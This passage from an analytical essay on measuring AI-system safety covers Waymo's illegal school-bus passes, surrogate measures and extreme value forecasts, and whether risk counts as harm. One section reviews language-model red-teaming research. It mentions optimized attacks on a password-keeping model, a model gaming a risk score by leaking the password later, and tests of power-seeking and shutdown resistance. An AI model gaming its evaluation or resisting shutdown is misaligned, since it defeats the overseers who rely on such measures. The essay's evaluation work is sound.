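0.02 × 0.01 × 0.16 = 0.000032

or about one serious injury in 31,000 passes. The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their middle values.

| Input | Low value | Result | High value | Result | High result divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child in the path | 0.5% | 1 in 125,000 | 5% | 1 in 12,500 | 10 |
| Car fails to stop | 0.1% | 1 in 310,000 | 10% | 1 in 3,100 | 100 |
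| Serious injury if hit | 3.4% (10 mph) | 1 in 150,000 | 50% (30 mph) | 1 in 10,000 | 15 |

The probability that the car fails to stop affects the result most because it is the least well-known of the three inputs and so has the widest range. Doubling any of the inputs would double the result. Waymo relied on the cars' ability to stop when it stressed that their pedestrian sensors had stayed fully functional.

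At Austin's rate of 1.5 passes a week, there would have been 54 passes in a 36-week school year. The middle values give 0.0017 serious injuries a year, or one every 580 years. With all three inputs at their high values, the chance of a serious injury is one in 400 per pass, and the city could expect one about every seven years. With all three at their low values, the chance is about one in six million per pass. The extremes differ by a factor of nearly 15,000, so quoting only the middle result would be misleading.

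The calculation is still useful because it shows that anyone who considers the passes almost harmless has to believe the cars would nearly always stop for a child, while anyone who considers the passes very dangerous has to believe the cars would often fail to. An independent tester could check how reliably the cars stop.

### When human drivers pass the bus too

The calculation assumes the right comparison is with a car that stops, so it counts all of the risk from a pass as extra. But on 12 January 2026, five other vehicles passed the same stopped bus as the Waymo car. If the comparison is with actual human drivers, the assessor has to subtract the risk those drivers would have created.

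Suppose Waymo's cars illegally pass one stopped bus in 200, and would fail to stop for a child 1% of the time. Also suppose human drivers pass one in 1,000, but those who do are distracted and would fail to stop 5% of the time. With the other inputs at their middle values, both create the same risk, about one serious injury in six million encounters with a stopped bus, although the robotaxis break the law five times as often. Waymo could truthfully say that replacing human drivers had caused no extra harm, even though the school district would be right that the cars were endangering children.

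A driver who obeys the law is the better baseline for judging whether a car should have passed the bus. Beckers and colleagues tie the default to what people can reasonably expect, and a child getting off a school bus in Texas can expect traffic to stop. If the question is whether a city is better off with robotaxis, the better baseline is real drivers. An assessor should report both, because a company that can choose its baseline after seeing the figures will nearly always find one that makes it look good.

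A simple comparison with what would have happened without the Waymo car can miss harm when another car is following. Suppose the Waymo car had hit a child whom the next car would otherwise have hit a second later. The child would have had the same injury without the Waymo car, so the comparison wrongly finds that the Waymo car did no harm. Beckers and colleagues avoid this by letting the assessor hold some facts fixed while changing the action. The second car didn't actually hit the child, so the assessor can keep that fact, remove the Waymo car, and find that the child is uninjured. Richens and colleagues have a more complicated version of their definition for such cases, but Beckers and colleagues object that it doesn't explain how to choose which causal paths to count.

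Removing a safeguard can improve the outcome. The Waymo car might have stayed where it was on 12 January if the remote assistant had not given it a wrong answer. An assessor who assumed that every safeguard reduces risk would have missed this possibility.

### How much depends on the simulator

A re-simulation can be no more accurate than its model of other people. Schwall and colleagues used models that give a single reaction to each situation, for simplicity and transparency, and acknowledged that real drivers vary. Suppose a following driver will avoid a collision by reacting within 1.5 seconds. A model with a typical reaction time of one second will record no collision. But if one driver in 10 takes longer than 1.5 seconds, 100 situations like this would produce about 10 collisions, and the simulator would count none. It can also overcount collisions when a typical driver would crash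 but a quick one wouldn't.

Some assumptions are matters of judgment. In one case, a driver in the wrong lane was approaching the Waymo car late at night. The engineers assumed the driver was badly impaired or tired and would not have swerved, so the simulator produced a 29 mph collision with the Waymo car, which had already stopped. The assumption is sensible and counts against Waymo, but a different one could have removed one of the eight worst collisions in the study.

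According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), Waymo tests some of its assumptions on closed courses, such as whether a real car brakes as hard as the simulated one. These tests confirm how the car behaves, but not how other people would have reacted to it. A better test would start the simulator a few seconds before real collisions and count how many it reproduced. If it missed a third of them, its count of prevented collisions would probably be too low.

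### Safeguards that fail together

Multiplying probabilities works only if each one already takes the others into account. The sensors may almost never miss a child in plain view, but the child most likely to be hurt is one who steps out from in front of the bus, where neither a camera nor a human driver can see much. A car has less time to brake for that child, so it is more likely to hit them, and to do so at a higher speed. Two of Waymo's eight worst collisions involved a vehicle coming from behind an obstruction, and in one of them the simulated car had too little time to slow down much.

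Suppose four in five of the children in the car's path are in plain view. The car would fail to stop for 0.1% of them and would hit those at 10 mph. The fifth child steps out from in front of the bus. The car would fail to stop for 10% of such children, and would hit those at 30 mph. An analyst who averaged each input separately would multiply a 2.1% chance of failing to stop by a 13% chance of serious injury and get 0.26%. The correct figure is

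0.8 × 0.001 × 0.034 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.0%

which is nearly four times as high. Almost all of the danger comes from the hidden children, so a test on visible pedestrians would reveal very little about it.

The NRC looks for a similar problem, which it calls a "windowed event", where two pieces of safety equipment are out of action at the same time. In one of its examples, a backup generator fails a monthly test, and analysts conclude that it could have been broken since the last successful test. During that month, the other generator was out of service for five days of planned maintenance, so the plant may have had neither for those five days. Separate reports on each generator would have looked much less serious.

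Even the NRC misses some overlapping failures, because operators don't usually have to report the failure of one of several duplicate systems, and analysts search back no more than a year. Assessing AI systems is harder still, because the same software often runs both the system and its safeguards. For example, a car that misreads a scene may misjudge both the bus and the child as a result.

### Who makes the estimate

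Schwall and colleagues all worked for Waymo and used its proprietary models of human behavior. Each simulated collision made the company's record look worse, so they had a reason to prefer assumptions that produced fewer. To their credit, they published 27 simulated collisions that no outsider could have discovered. But nobody outside the company could re-run the simulations, and small changes to the models could have changed the total.

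In the nuclear program, by contrast, plant operators write the event reports, but analysts at the regulator, the NRC, estimate the risk. The operator can challenge the assumptions, and the NRC publishes the detailed analyses. The analysts aren't completely independent either, because the NRC uses their results to judge how well its own oversight is working. Partly for that reason, its commissioners insisted in 1998 that the analysis stay independent of the staff who license the plants.

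A regulator could handle the school bus case in a similar way without access to Waymo's simulator. The most uncertain input is how often the car fails to stop for a child, and the regulator could measure that on a test track with a parked bus and a child-sized dummy. By the rule of three, 30 runs without a collision would rule out a failure rate above 10%, and 300 would rule out a rate above 1%. The dummy would have to step out from in front of the bus in most of the runs, because those cases carry nearly all of the risk.

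## Predicting rare harm from frequent close calls

Using a surrogate measure takes less detailed knowledge of the system than working out what each failure could have done. The analyst counts a frequent, harmless event, such as hard braking, and uses the count to predict a rare, harmful one, such as a crash. This can save years of waiting for crashes, but only if the two events are related in the right way.

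### When a close call is a valid surrogate

A valid surrogate must share a causal path with the harm, and its rate must predict the harm's rate in data that the analyst didn't use to find the relationship.

Correlation alone doesn't meet the first condition. Drivers use their windshield wipers more on days with more crashes, because rain causes both, but using the wipers less would not make a car safer. The second condition guards against chance correlations. An analyst who compares 50 useless measures with last year's crashes should expect two or three to pass the usual 5% significance test by chance, and most of those will fail it on next year's crashes.

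Most researchers check only for correlation, because establishing a shared cause takes detailed crash investigations, as Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026) note in *From Lagging to Leading*. Many also don't check their results on new data.

### Measuring how close a close call was

Traffic engineers define a *conflict* as road users approaching each other so closely that they risk colliding unless one changes course or speed. Engineers have two common ways to measure how close a conflict came to a collision.

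*Time-to-collision* is the time left before two road users would collide if both kept their current speed and direction. For one car following another, it is the gap divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car moving at 15 meters per second, 20 meters behind a van moving at 5 meters per second, has a time-to-collision of 20 / (15 − 5) = 2 seconds. The analyst records the lowest value during the encounter. Many researchers treat any value below 1.5 seconds as serious, and a value of zero means a collision occurred.

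*HERMES* (2026), a paper on predicting conflicts at intersections, defines *post-encroachment time* as the interval between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. If a pedestrian steps clear of a car's path and the car crosses the same spot 0.8 seconds later, the post-encroachment time is 0.8 seconds. Time-to-collision can miss this case, because if the pedestrian was always going to be clear in time, the two were never on a collision course.

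For the Austin school buses, post-encroachment time would be more informative than a count of illegal passes, because a car that crosses a student's path half a second after the student is much more worrying than one that crosses it 10 seconds after. But neither post-encroachment time nor time-to-collision measures how severe a crash would be. Time-to-collision can be one second at 10 mph or at 60 mph, even though a crash at 60 mph would usually do much more harm.

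### Hard braking on 165,000 stretches of road

Li and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, tested whether roads with more hard braking also have more crashes. They matched about 1.7 million police-reported crashes, from ten years of records in California and Virginia, to roughly 165,600 road segments. Their braking data came from cars using Google's Android Auto in September 2025. They then used a regression to estimate how the crash rate changed with the braking rate, allowing for road type, number of lanes, ramps and bends.

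Eighteen times as many segments had recorded hard braking as had recorded crashes. In both states, segments with more hard braking also had more crashes. The relationship was statistically significant, but it was much stronger in Virginia than in California. The coefficient on the logarithm of the braking rate was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. If these are natural logarithms, a segment with ten times as much hard braking had about 70% more crashes in Virginia and about 5% more in California.

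Li and colleagues overstate the case for California when they call hard braking a reliable proxy for crash risk. They highlight a freeway merge in the San Francisco Bay Area that had more than 80 crashes in ten years and a hard-braking rate over 70 times the average for the state's freeways. That much extra braking would correspond to only about 9% more crashes under the California coefficient.

The study also doesn't show that braking predicts crashes in new data. The regression used all the crashes to estimate the relationship, and most of the crashes happened before the braking. Because the study compares places, it can't show whether a driver or a software version that brakes hard less often will crash less often.

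*Enhancing Traffic Safety Analysis with Digital Twin Technology* (2025) warns that crashes often happen without any evasive action beforehand, and that evasive action doesn't always indicate danger. Counts of braking are therefore a flawed measure of danger, especially for automated cars. They include a car braking for a plastic bag but miss a car's failure to detect a pedestrian until it hits one.

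### Extrapolating from conflicts to collisions

Analysts can use extreme value theory to estimate the number of collisions from conflicts alone. Engineers use this branch of statistics, which deals with the largest or smallest values in a dataset, to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels. For traffic, the analyst sets a time threshold, keeps only the conflicts below it, fits a curve to how quickly they become rarer as the time approaches zero seconds, and extends the curve to zero.

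The usual curve is the *generalized Pareto distribution*, which approximates the extreme tail of a very wide range of distributions. It gives

P(collision | conflict) = (1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where u is the threshold in seconds, σ describes how far conflicts typically fall below it, and ξ describes the shape of the tail. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−u/σ), and σ is simply the average shortfall below the threshold. Multiplying by the number of conflicts gives the expected number of collisions.

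Suppose that in one year a fleet records no collisions but 400 conflicts with a time-to-collision below 1.5 seconds. An analyst assumes that ξ is zero and tries three thresholds on the same data.

| Threshold | Conflicts below it | Average shortfall | Chance that a conflict is a collision | Expected collisions a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds | 400 | 0.30 seconds | 0.67% | 2.7 |
| 1.0 second | 60 | 0.20 seconds | 0.67% | 0.40 |
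| 0.5 seconds | 5 | 0.15 seconds | 3.6% | 0.18 |

The highest estimate is 15 times the lowest. A loose threshold includes ordinary driving, which may follow a different curve from real emergencies and so bias the result. A strict threshold leaves too few conflicts to fit. If the five closest conflicts had been below the threshold by an average of 0.20 seconds instead of 0.15, the last estimate would have more than doubled, to 0.41.

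Analysts often choose the threshold by looking for a straight stretch in a graph, or by keeping a fixed share of the data. In *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation in peak over threshold*, Yue, Guo and colleagues (2025) list earlier researchers who kept the top 5%, 10% or 12%, and call such choices subjective. They estimate the threshold from the data along with the rest of the curve. At three intersections in Surrey, British Columbia, this predicted crashes more accurately than choosing the threshold from graphs. The method removes some of the analyst's discretion, but the result still depends on which family of curves the analyst picks for ordinary conflicts.

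The predicted number of collisions depends just as much on ξ, which sets the shape of the tail. With 400 conflicts, the margin of error on ξ is about 0.1 either way. If σ stays at 0.30, the formula predicts 0.39 collisions a year when ξ is −0.1 and 6.9 when ξ is 0.1. When ξ is −0.2, the curve stops exactly at zero seconds, so the formula predicts that the fleet will never have a collision.

### Checking the method at five intersections

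Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, compared such predictions with real crashes. They simulated an hour of traffic five times at each of five intersections in Leeds, England. They fitted the curve to the simulated conflicts without crash data, then checked the results against police records for 2021 to 2023.

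One simulator used a machine learning model trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic. Fitting a curve to each simulated hour and averaging the results gave five predictions, all within the 95% intervals around the actual crash rates. Pooling the five hours and fitting one curve gave only three predictions within those intervals. At one intersection, the separate fits predicted 1.79 crashes a year and the pooled fit predicted 0.01. The actual rate was one a year.

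Scoring five out of five is limited evidence for the method, because the intersections had only 17 crashes in total over three years and the intervals are wide. Someone who guessed 1.5 crashes a year for every intersection would also have scored five out of five. In the method's favor, both ways of fitting the curve correctly identified the most dangerous intersection.

A fitted curve can also rule out crashes altogether. At another intersection, the curve from the pooled fit ended at a time-to-collision of about 0.2 seconds. A crash means a time-to-collision of zero, so the curve predicted no crashes, although police had recorded two there.

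The method needs realistic conflicts. Liu and colleagues got no usable predictions from a standard simulator that follows fixed driving rules, which they left at its default settings. Counting crashes directly in the machine learning simulator was no better. That simulator was trained on data with few or no crashes, and the count implied 47,304 crashes a year at an intersection that actually had fewer than three.

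### Forecasting rare behavior in language models

A language model can answer a few thousand test questions safely and still do something dangerous once it receives billions of queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, adapted extreme value theory to this problem in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025).

Predicting rare harm from close calls requires a measure of how close a harmless answer came to being harmful, similar to time-to-collision, which measures how close two cars came to crashing. One such measure is the *elicitation probability*, the probability that a given query produces the unwanted behavior if someone asks it again. A query that gets a refusal every time in a short test might still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000.

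The forecast has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p for each query in a test set.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare they are, and fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release.

In an invented example, the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of 0.0001, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 0.001. On a base-10 scale, −log p falls from 4 to 3, or by a quarter. A straight line means that it falls by a quarter of its current value each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

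| Riskiest query in | −log₁₀ p | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.0001 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.001 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.0056 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 0.021 (forecast) |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most tests, they saved computing time by measuring the probability of one specific harmful sentence instead of harmful answers in general.

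The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was off by an average of 2.4 orders. The forecasts came within a factor of 10 of the true value 72% of the time. If the 1.7 average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of those misses probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average error in the probability itself was below 0.02.

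The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. It is better to forecast too high than too low, because a low forecast can lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

The method did better in a smaller test that sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, and looked for a keyword from the instructions. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude. The method also worked fairly well for multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down, though these answers may not match what a model would do in practice.

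### Later tests of the forecasts

Jones and colleagues drew their test queries and their "deployment" queries from the same source, which made forecasting easier. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real user prompts labeled toxic in a public dataset. They measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

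Random error is an unlikely explanation, because Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that it usually makes these forecasts too high. One likely cause is that some of the most dangerous kinds of prompts are too rare to appear in a test set. In an experiment they built to show this, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were attacks that a computer had optimized against it. A deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one such attack, but a test set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none. The forecast line is then fitted only to milder prompts, which provide no information about the attacks.

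To fix this, they train the model until its riskiest scores follow the line. In the password experiment, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also made the model safer. But they warn that a model trained against a risk score can lower the score without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its answer.

Another weakness of the original work was that it relied on one specific harmful sentence. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the probability of any harmful answer. Its method samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which gives harmful answers more often, and then reweights the results to match the original model. This takes a tenth to a twentieth as many samples as direct testing. The probability of a harmful answer can be very small. One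 version of Llama, Meta's open model, answered 1.6% of 313 harmful queries when each was asked once, but 74% at least once when each was asked 10,000 times.

Angell and colleagues report that these estimates accurately predict the worst case among unseen queries, but their test was easy. They wrote 25 rewordings of each of 309 queries and split them at random, so the test set contained other rewordings of nearly every "unseen" query. The test wasn't trivial, because rewording alone could change the probability of harm by orders of magnitude, but it didn't cover new kinds of query.

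Small samples can also produce errors that are hard to detect. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) describes a pilot with 2,000 prompts in which adding noise to a model's inputs appeared to raise ξ for the toxicity of its answers by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. The curve passed a standard test of fit both times, so a good fit is weak evidence that a sample is large enough.

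A developer can avoid extrapolation for behavior that isn't too rare. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes giving a new model the openings of real conversations with earlier models and counting how often its next reply misbehaves. The developer can state the expected rate before release and then compare it with what users encounter, which provides the check on new data that a surrogate needs. But this approach is too imprecise for very rare events, as *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out. By the rule of three, 100,000 replies without a failure are compatible with a rate of 30,000 failures in a billion.

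### Heinrich's triangle

The belief that small accidents predict large ones is much older than these methods. In 1931, Herbert Heinrich, who worked in insurance, proposed that for every major injury at work there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Safety managers still draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many concluded that preventing accidents without injury would prevent a proportional share of major injuries.

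The ratio varies. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations* describes a later version with 10 minor injuries, 30 near misses and 600 unsafe acts for each major injury.

Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, separate the theory's claim that the ratio exists from its claim that mild and severe accidents have similar causes. The second claim matters more for prevention. Suppose a robotaxi fleet has 300 minor failures a year, of which 290 are parking scrapes and 10 are late detections of pedestrians. Its one serious injury comes from a late detection. Better parking software could eliminate 97% of the minor failures without changing the risk of serious injury.

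Something like this seems to have happened in American workplaces. The rate of recordable injuries, which are mostly those that need more than first aid, has fallen across industries. But the death rate has stayed about the same for over a decade, at an average of 14 workers a day, according to *Safety in the Boardroom* by CSRA, a construction safety research group. CSRA calls the triangle's ratios a myth.

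In *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (2020), Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues examined 17 years of data covering more than three trillion hours of work and found no discernible association between the rate of recordable injuries and deaths. They also found that recordable injuries occur almost entirely at random. This weakens the first finding a little, because a rate that is mostly noise would correlate poorly with deaths even if injuries and deaths had the same causes. Either way, a company can't use a low injury rate as evidence that it has prevented deaths.

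In mining, by contrast, *Heinrich Revisited* (2020) found that less severe incidents at a mine can predict deaths there the following year, though with significant caveats. Both results can be right. A mine with unstable roofs and careless managers may have more injuries of every kind, so its minor injuries help an inspector decide where to go first. But preventing minor injuries at that mine, for example by handing out better gloves, wouldn't necessarily save lives.

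Reducing a minor failure can create a worse one. For example, the feature that keeps Waymo's cars from blocking buses caused them to drive past stopped school buses.

### When extrapolation breaks

Every method here assumes that the future will produce the same mixture of events as the past. A software release can suddenly break that assumption, as Waymo's did in August 2025. Engineers can also unintentionally break the link between a surrogate and crashes by improving the surrogate itself. If they tune a car to brake more gently, hard braking will become less frequent whether or not crashes do.

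Extreme value theory treats a dangerous input as a rare draw from a large population. This assumption fails when an attacker discovers such an input, because they can send it every time. In the password experiment, optimized attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts only because the researchers chose that figure. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study attackers who adapt to the model, or users who start to use it in new ways.

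The assumption also fails when severe harm has a different cause from the mild events. The pass on 12 January 2026 followed a remote assistant's wrong answer, so an analyst could not have predicted it from close calls caused by the driving software alone. An analyst can check for this problem by tracing past severe events back to how they began. If only eight of a fleet's 20 worst crashes began with the kind of conflict the fleet records, a forecast based on those conflicts covers about 40% of such crashes, however well the curve fits.

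## Weighting risk against harm that happened

Suppose one robotaxi fleet has 1,000 failures in a year, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing someone, but nobody gets hurt. Another fleet has no such failures, but one of its cars brakes clumsily and bruises a passenger. Even after estimating the probabilities, an assessor still has to decide how much weight to give the possible deaths and the actual bruise to say which fleet did worse.

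### Is a risk itself a harm?

It would help to know whether the first fleet harmed anyone. Finkelstein (2003) argued in *Is Risk a Harm?* that a risk can harm people even if no injury follows. People have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks, and other things being equal they prefer not to face a chance of injury. Exposing them to one frustrates that preference and so leaves them worse off. The risk has to be real, not just imagined, and Finkelstein measures it by how often similar acts lead to injury. By this argument, a car that narrowly misses a student slightly harms the student, even if the student never notices.

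Bowen (2022) replies in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'* that people dislike risk only because they dislike what it may lead to. Someone who hopes for snow so they can ski gains nothing from the snow if they don't go skiing. Likewise, someone who wants to avoid a risk so they can avoid an injury loses nothing if the injury never comes. Bowen accepts that a few people may dislike risk for its own sake, and that it may harm them. But playing Russian roulette with a sleeping housemate is seriously wrong whatever the housemate's preferences are, so harm can't fully explain why it is wrong.

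Rowe (2021), in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, asks when a risk would begin to harm someone. In Rowe's example, a machine spins 20 lottery balls and fires a gun at an unsuspecting man on a bench if it draws number 13. There is no risk before the machine starts, and the outcome is settled once it has drawn a ball, so the risk could harm him only while the balls are spinning. But suppose someone could predict perfectly that number 13 would not come up. A guardian of the man's interests who knew of the prediction would pay nothing to remove the risk, which suggests that the risk was not harming him.

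In *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, Stefánsson answers by redefining risk as the degree of belief of an ideal reasoner who knows every relevant fact anyone could know. Risk then depends on facts about the world, like temperature, which can make a run unsafe whether or not the runner checks it. If a perfect prediction was possible, the man on the bench was never at risk, and Rowe's example proves nothing. This is a good defense of the idea, but the definition would give strange results in a safety record. The more an investigator could in principle have known about a harmless failure, the closer its risk would come to zero, because the ideal reasoner would have foreseen that it would be harmless.

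Other defenders of the idea rely on something more specific than a preference. Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, argues that putting people at risk in an attempt to hurt them can damage their dignity. This argument fits the roulette player better than it fits an unintended software fault. Maheshwari (2021), in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, concludes that risk harms people only through its effects, such as distress, and only in a narrow range of cases. A parent who starts losing sleep after reading about the school bus passes in Austin has suffered such an effect, and an assessor should record it as realized harm.

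The debate is still open. Yan Kai Zhou (2024), in *Undesirably risky affairs*, defends a desire-based account like Finkelstein's, while acknowledging that most scholars reject it. But an assessor doesn't have to wait for the debate to be settled. Maheshwari (2024), in *A unificationist approach to wrongful pure risking*, argues that risking someone's death is wrong, even if they survive unharmed, because killing is wrong. This also explains why risking a death is worse than risking a bruise. This position is the most useful for keeping a safety record, because an assessor can take the first fleet's 1,000 failures seriously without claiming that anybody lost anything.

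### What the Supreme Court decided about unrealized risk

Courts usually require harm before they award damages. Adar and Perry (2023) note in *Negligence Without Harm* that judges and scholars often describe this as a general feature of tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs. However, Scheuerman, in *Against Liability for Private Risk-Exposure*, describes American courts as "intractably divided" over whether people can sue over a defective product that hasn't yet hurt them, and argues against allowing such suits.

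The US Supreme Court considered unrealized risk in a case about a crude automated system. TransUnion, a credit reporting company, sold a service that checked consumers' names against a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The software compared only first and last names, so it flagged thousands of innocent people. In 2011, a car dealership refused to sell a car to Sergio Ramirez because of such an alert. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with alerts in their files. During the seven months the case covered, TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses. The alerts on the other 6,332 stayed in its own records.

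In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that the 1,853 class members had suffered reputational harm and could seek damages for TransUnion's careless checking, but that the other 6,332 could not. The opinion states the rule as "No concrete harm, no standing." A lower court had approved about $4,900 per person, or $40 million in total. At that rate, the 1,853 would have received about $9 million.

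The software made the same kind of mistake in all 8,185 files, and about 23% of the mistakes reached a business during those seven months. According to JD Supra's *No Concrete Harm, No Standing*, the Court explained why the rest didn't count as harm by comparing the people in those files to someone who drives home a quarter of a mile ahead of a reckless driver and never encounters that driver. The Court left open whether distress about a risk would be enough.

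SCOTUSblog's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) records a 5–4 vote. In dissent, Justice Kagan questioned why the majority thought it speculative that a company that sells credit reports would sell these ones. She and the majority disagreed about the conditional harm probability. The reckless driver comparison suggests that it was low and that the danger had passed, while Kagan thought it was high.

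The ruling limits damages more than it limits prevention, since the majority accepted that people can ask a court for an order to stop a future harm if the risk is imminent and substantial enough. US law goes further for vehicles by requiring a recall when a defect creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, and Waymo recalled its cars over the school buses without a reported injury. This is compatible with the limit on damages because damages make up for a past loss, while a recall prevents a future one. Someone using a safety record should therefore look at realized harm when deciding compensation and at risk when deciding what to fix.

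### Counting one harm twice

Treating risk as a harm also makes it easy to count the same harm twice. Bowen imagines two people who get the same electric shock, which does each of them 100 units of harm. One had faced a 50% chance of the shock and the other a 25% chance. If the risks were harms too, worth 50 and 25 units, the totals would be 150 and 125. That seems wrong, because both people suffered the same shock.

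Finkelstein's solution is that the harm of the risk is "absorbed" into the injury if the injury happens, so both totals are 100. Bowen objects that identical shocks would then make the first person only 50 units worse off but the second person 75.

For a safety record, there is a further problem. Absorption removes the double counting from each injury but leaves nearly all of it in the total. Suppose each failure has a probability p of causing a loss L. If the assessor records L when the loss happens and p × L when it doesn't, the average entry is

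p × L + (1 − p) × p × L = p × L × (2 − p)

If a failure has probability p of causing a loss L, its average loss is p × L. An assessment that records L when the loss occurs and p × L when it doesn't will, on average, record almost twice the real damage when p is small. For example, if ten failures each have a 10% chance of causing a $5,000 loss, the expected damage is $5,000. If exactly one loss occurs, the assessment records $5,000 for that failure and $500 for each of the other nine, or $9,500 in total. Someone who believes that risk is a harm might defend the larger figure, but it isn't a sound estimate of damage.

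The law usually avoids this by charging only for the loss. A company that pays $5,000 for one failure in ten pays an average of $500 per failure, which equals the expected harm. *Offsetting Risks* argues that even this can be too much. Suppose a careful choice would still have carried a 10% chance of a $4,000 loss. The careless choice added only $100 of expected harm, a fifth of the $500, so under the article's approach the injurer would pay only $1,000 when the loss occurs. A safety record also overcounts if it attributes to an AI system all of the harm it caused when the alternative would have caused most of it anyway.

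### Putting everything on one scale

The simplest way to compare the two fleets is to convert everything into expected harm. The first fleet's 1,000 failures amount to 1,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.1 expected deaths. The chance of at least one death is about 9.5%, so the fleet's injury record would be empty in more than nine years out of ten.

The assessor needs severity weights to compare this with the bruise. The US Department of Transportation, for example, values preventing a minor injury at 0.3% of the value of preventing a death, and a serious injury at 10.5%. Other scales use very different weights.

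| Severity scale | Death | Minor injury | 1,000 failures score | One minor injury scores | Which is worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Transportation | 1 | 0.003 | 0.1 | 0.003 | The failures, by 33 times |
| Death counts as ten minor injuries | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Equal |
| Points from 1 to 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | The injury, by 2 times |

The last scale, common in workplace risk assessments, is a poor choice here. Its points only rank outcomes, but multiplying them by a probability treats a death as five times as bad as a bruise. Even on the department's scale, a serious injury instead of a bruise would score 0.105, slightly more than the 1,000 failures.

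The result also depends on the probability of death. On the department's scale, the failures are worse as long as each has more than about a 1-in-330,000 chance of killing someone. The ranking would therefore change only if the estimate of 1 in 10,000 were more than about 33 times too high. That margin is much smaller than the gap between the low and high estimates for a school bus pass, which differed by a factor of nearly 15,000.

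Uncertainty can also raise the expected harm. Suppose the assessor thinks the chance of death is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. The midpoint on a scale of powers of ten is 1 in 10,000, but the average of the two probabilities is about 1 in 2,000, so the expected number of deaths is about five times what the midpoint implies. An assessor who uses only the midpoint will underestimate the expected harm from the failures they understand least.

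A single scale also leaves out who bears the risk. *Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis* shows that learning how a risk varies between people doesn't change their total expected welfare.

The same paper adds that this information can still change the value economists put on reducing the risk. The expected number of deaths is 0.1 whether a thousand children each face a 1-in-10,000 chance of death or one child faces a 1-in-10 chance. Most people would want to know which case they were dealing with, especially if the danger fell on one school.

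### Classes of severity and remaining safeguards

European aviation authorities sort events into classes so they don't have to estimate an exact probability. The European risk classification scheme, defined in the European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2020/2034 and in use since 2023, gives each event a letter and a number. The letter describes the most likely accident the event could have become. It ranges from A, which means an accident wasn't likely, to X, which means a catastrophe with many deaths. The letter I means an accident with one death or a life-changing injury.

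The number, from 0 to 9, describes how much protection remained between the event and that accident. The scheme lists eight kinds of safeguard, with weights that add up to 18. The analyst adds the weights of the safeguards that stopped the event or remained to stop it, then halves the total and rounds up. Zero means that no safeguard remained and the accident happened.

A Waymo car's pass of a bus on 12 January 2026 illustrates the scheme, although the scheme was not designed for cars. A remote assistant wrongly told the car that the bus had no active signals. The most likely accident was the car hitting one student, so the letter is I. The safeguards below are adapted from aviation, and some entries are matters of judgment.

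| Safeguard | Weight | What happened | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design of the vehicle and equipment | 5 | Failed: the design let one wrong answer send the car past the bus | 0 |
| Planning before the trip | 2 | Not applicable | 0 |
| Rules and procedures | 3 | Failed: the car didn't follow the law on school buses | 0 |
| Awareness and action | 2 | Failed: the assistant misread the scene | 0 |
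| Warnings | 3 | Failed: the lights and stop arms didn't keep the car waiting | 0 |
| Late recovery | 1 | Assumed to remain: the car could have braked for a student | 1 |
| Protection or luck | 1 | Assumed to have worked: there was no crash | 1 |
| Low energy | 1 | Not applicable: a moving car can kill a child | 0 |

The total is 2, which gives a class of I1, one step from an actual accident. But Waymo could argue that the car's design had not failed, because its sensors and brakes were working. Accepting that argument would add five points and change the class to I4.

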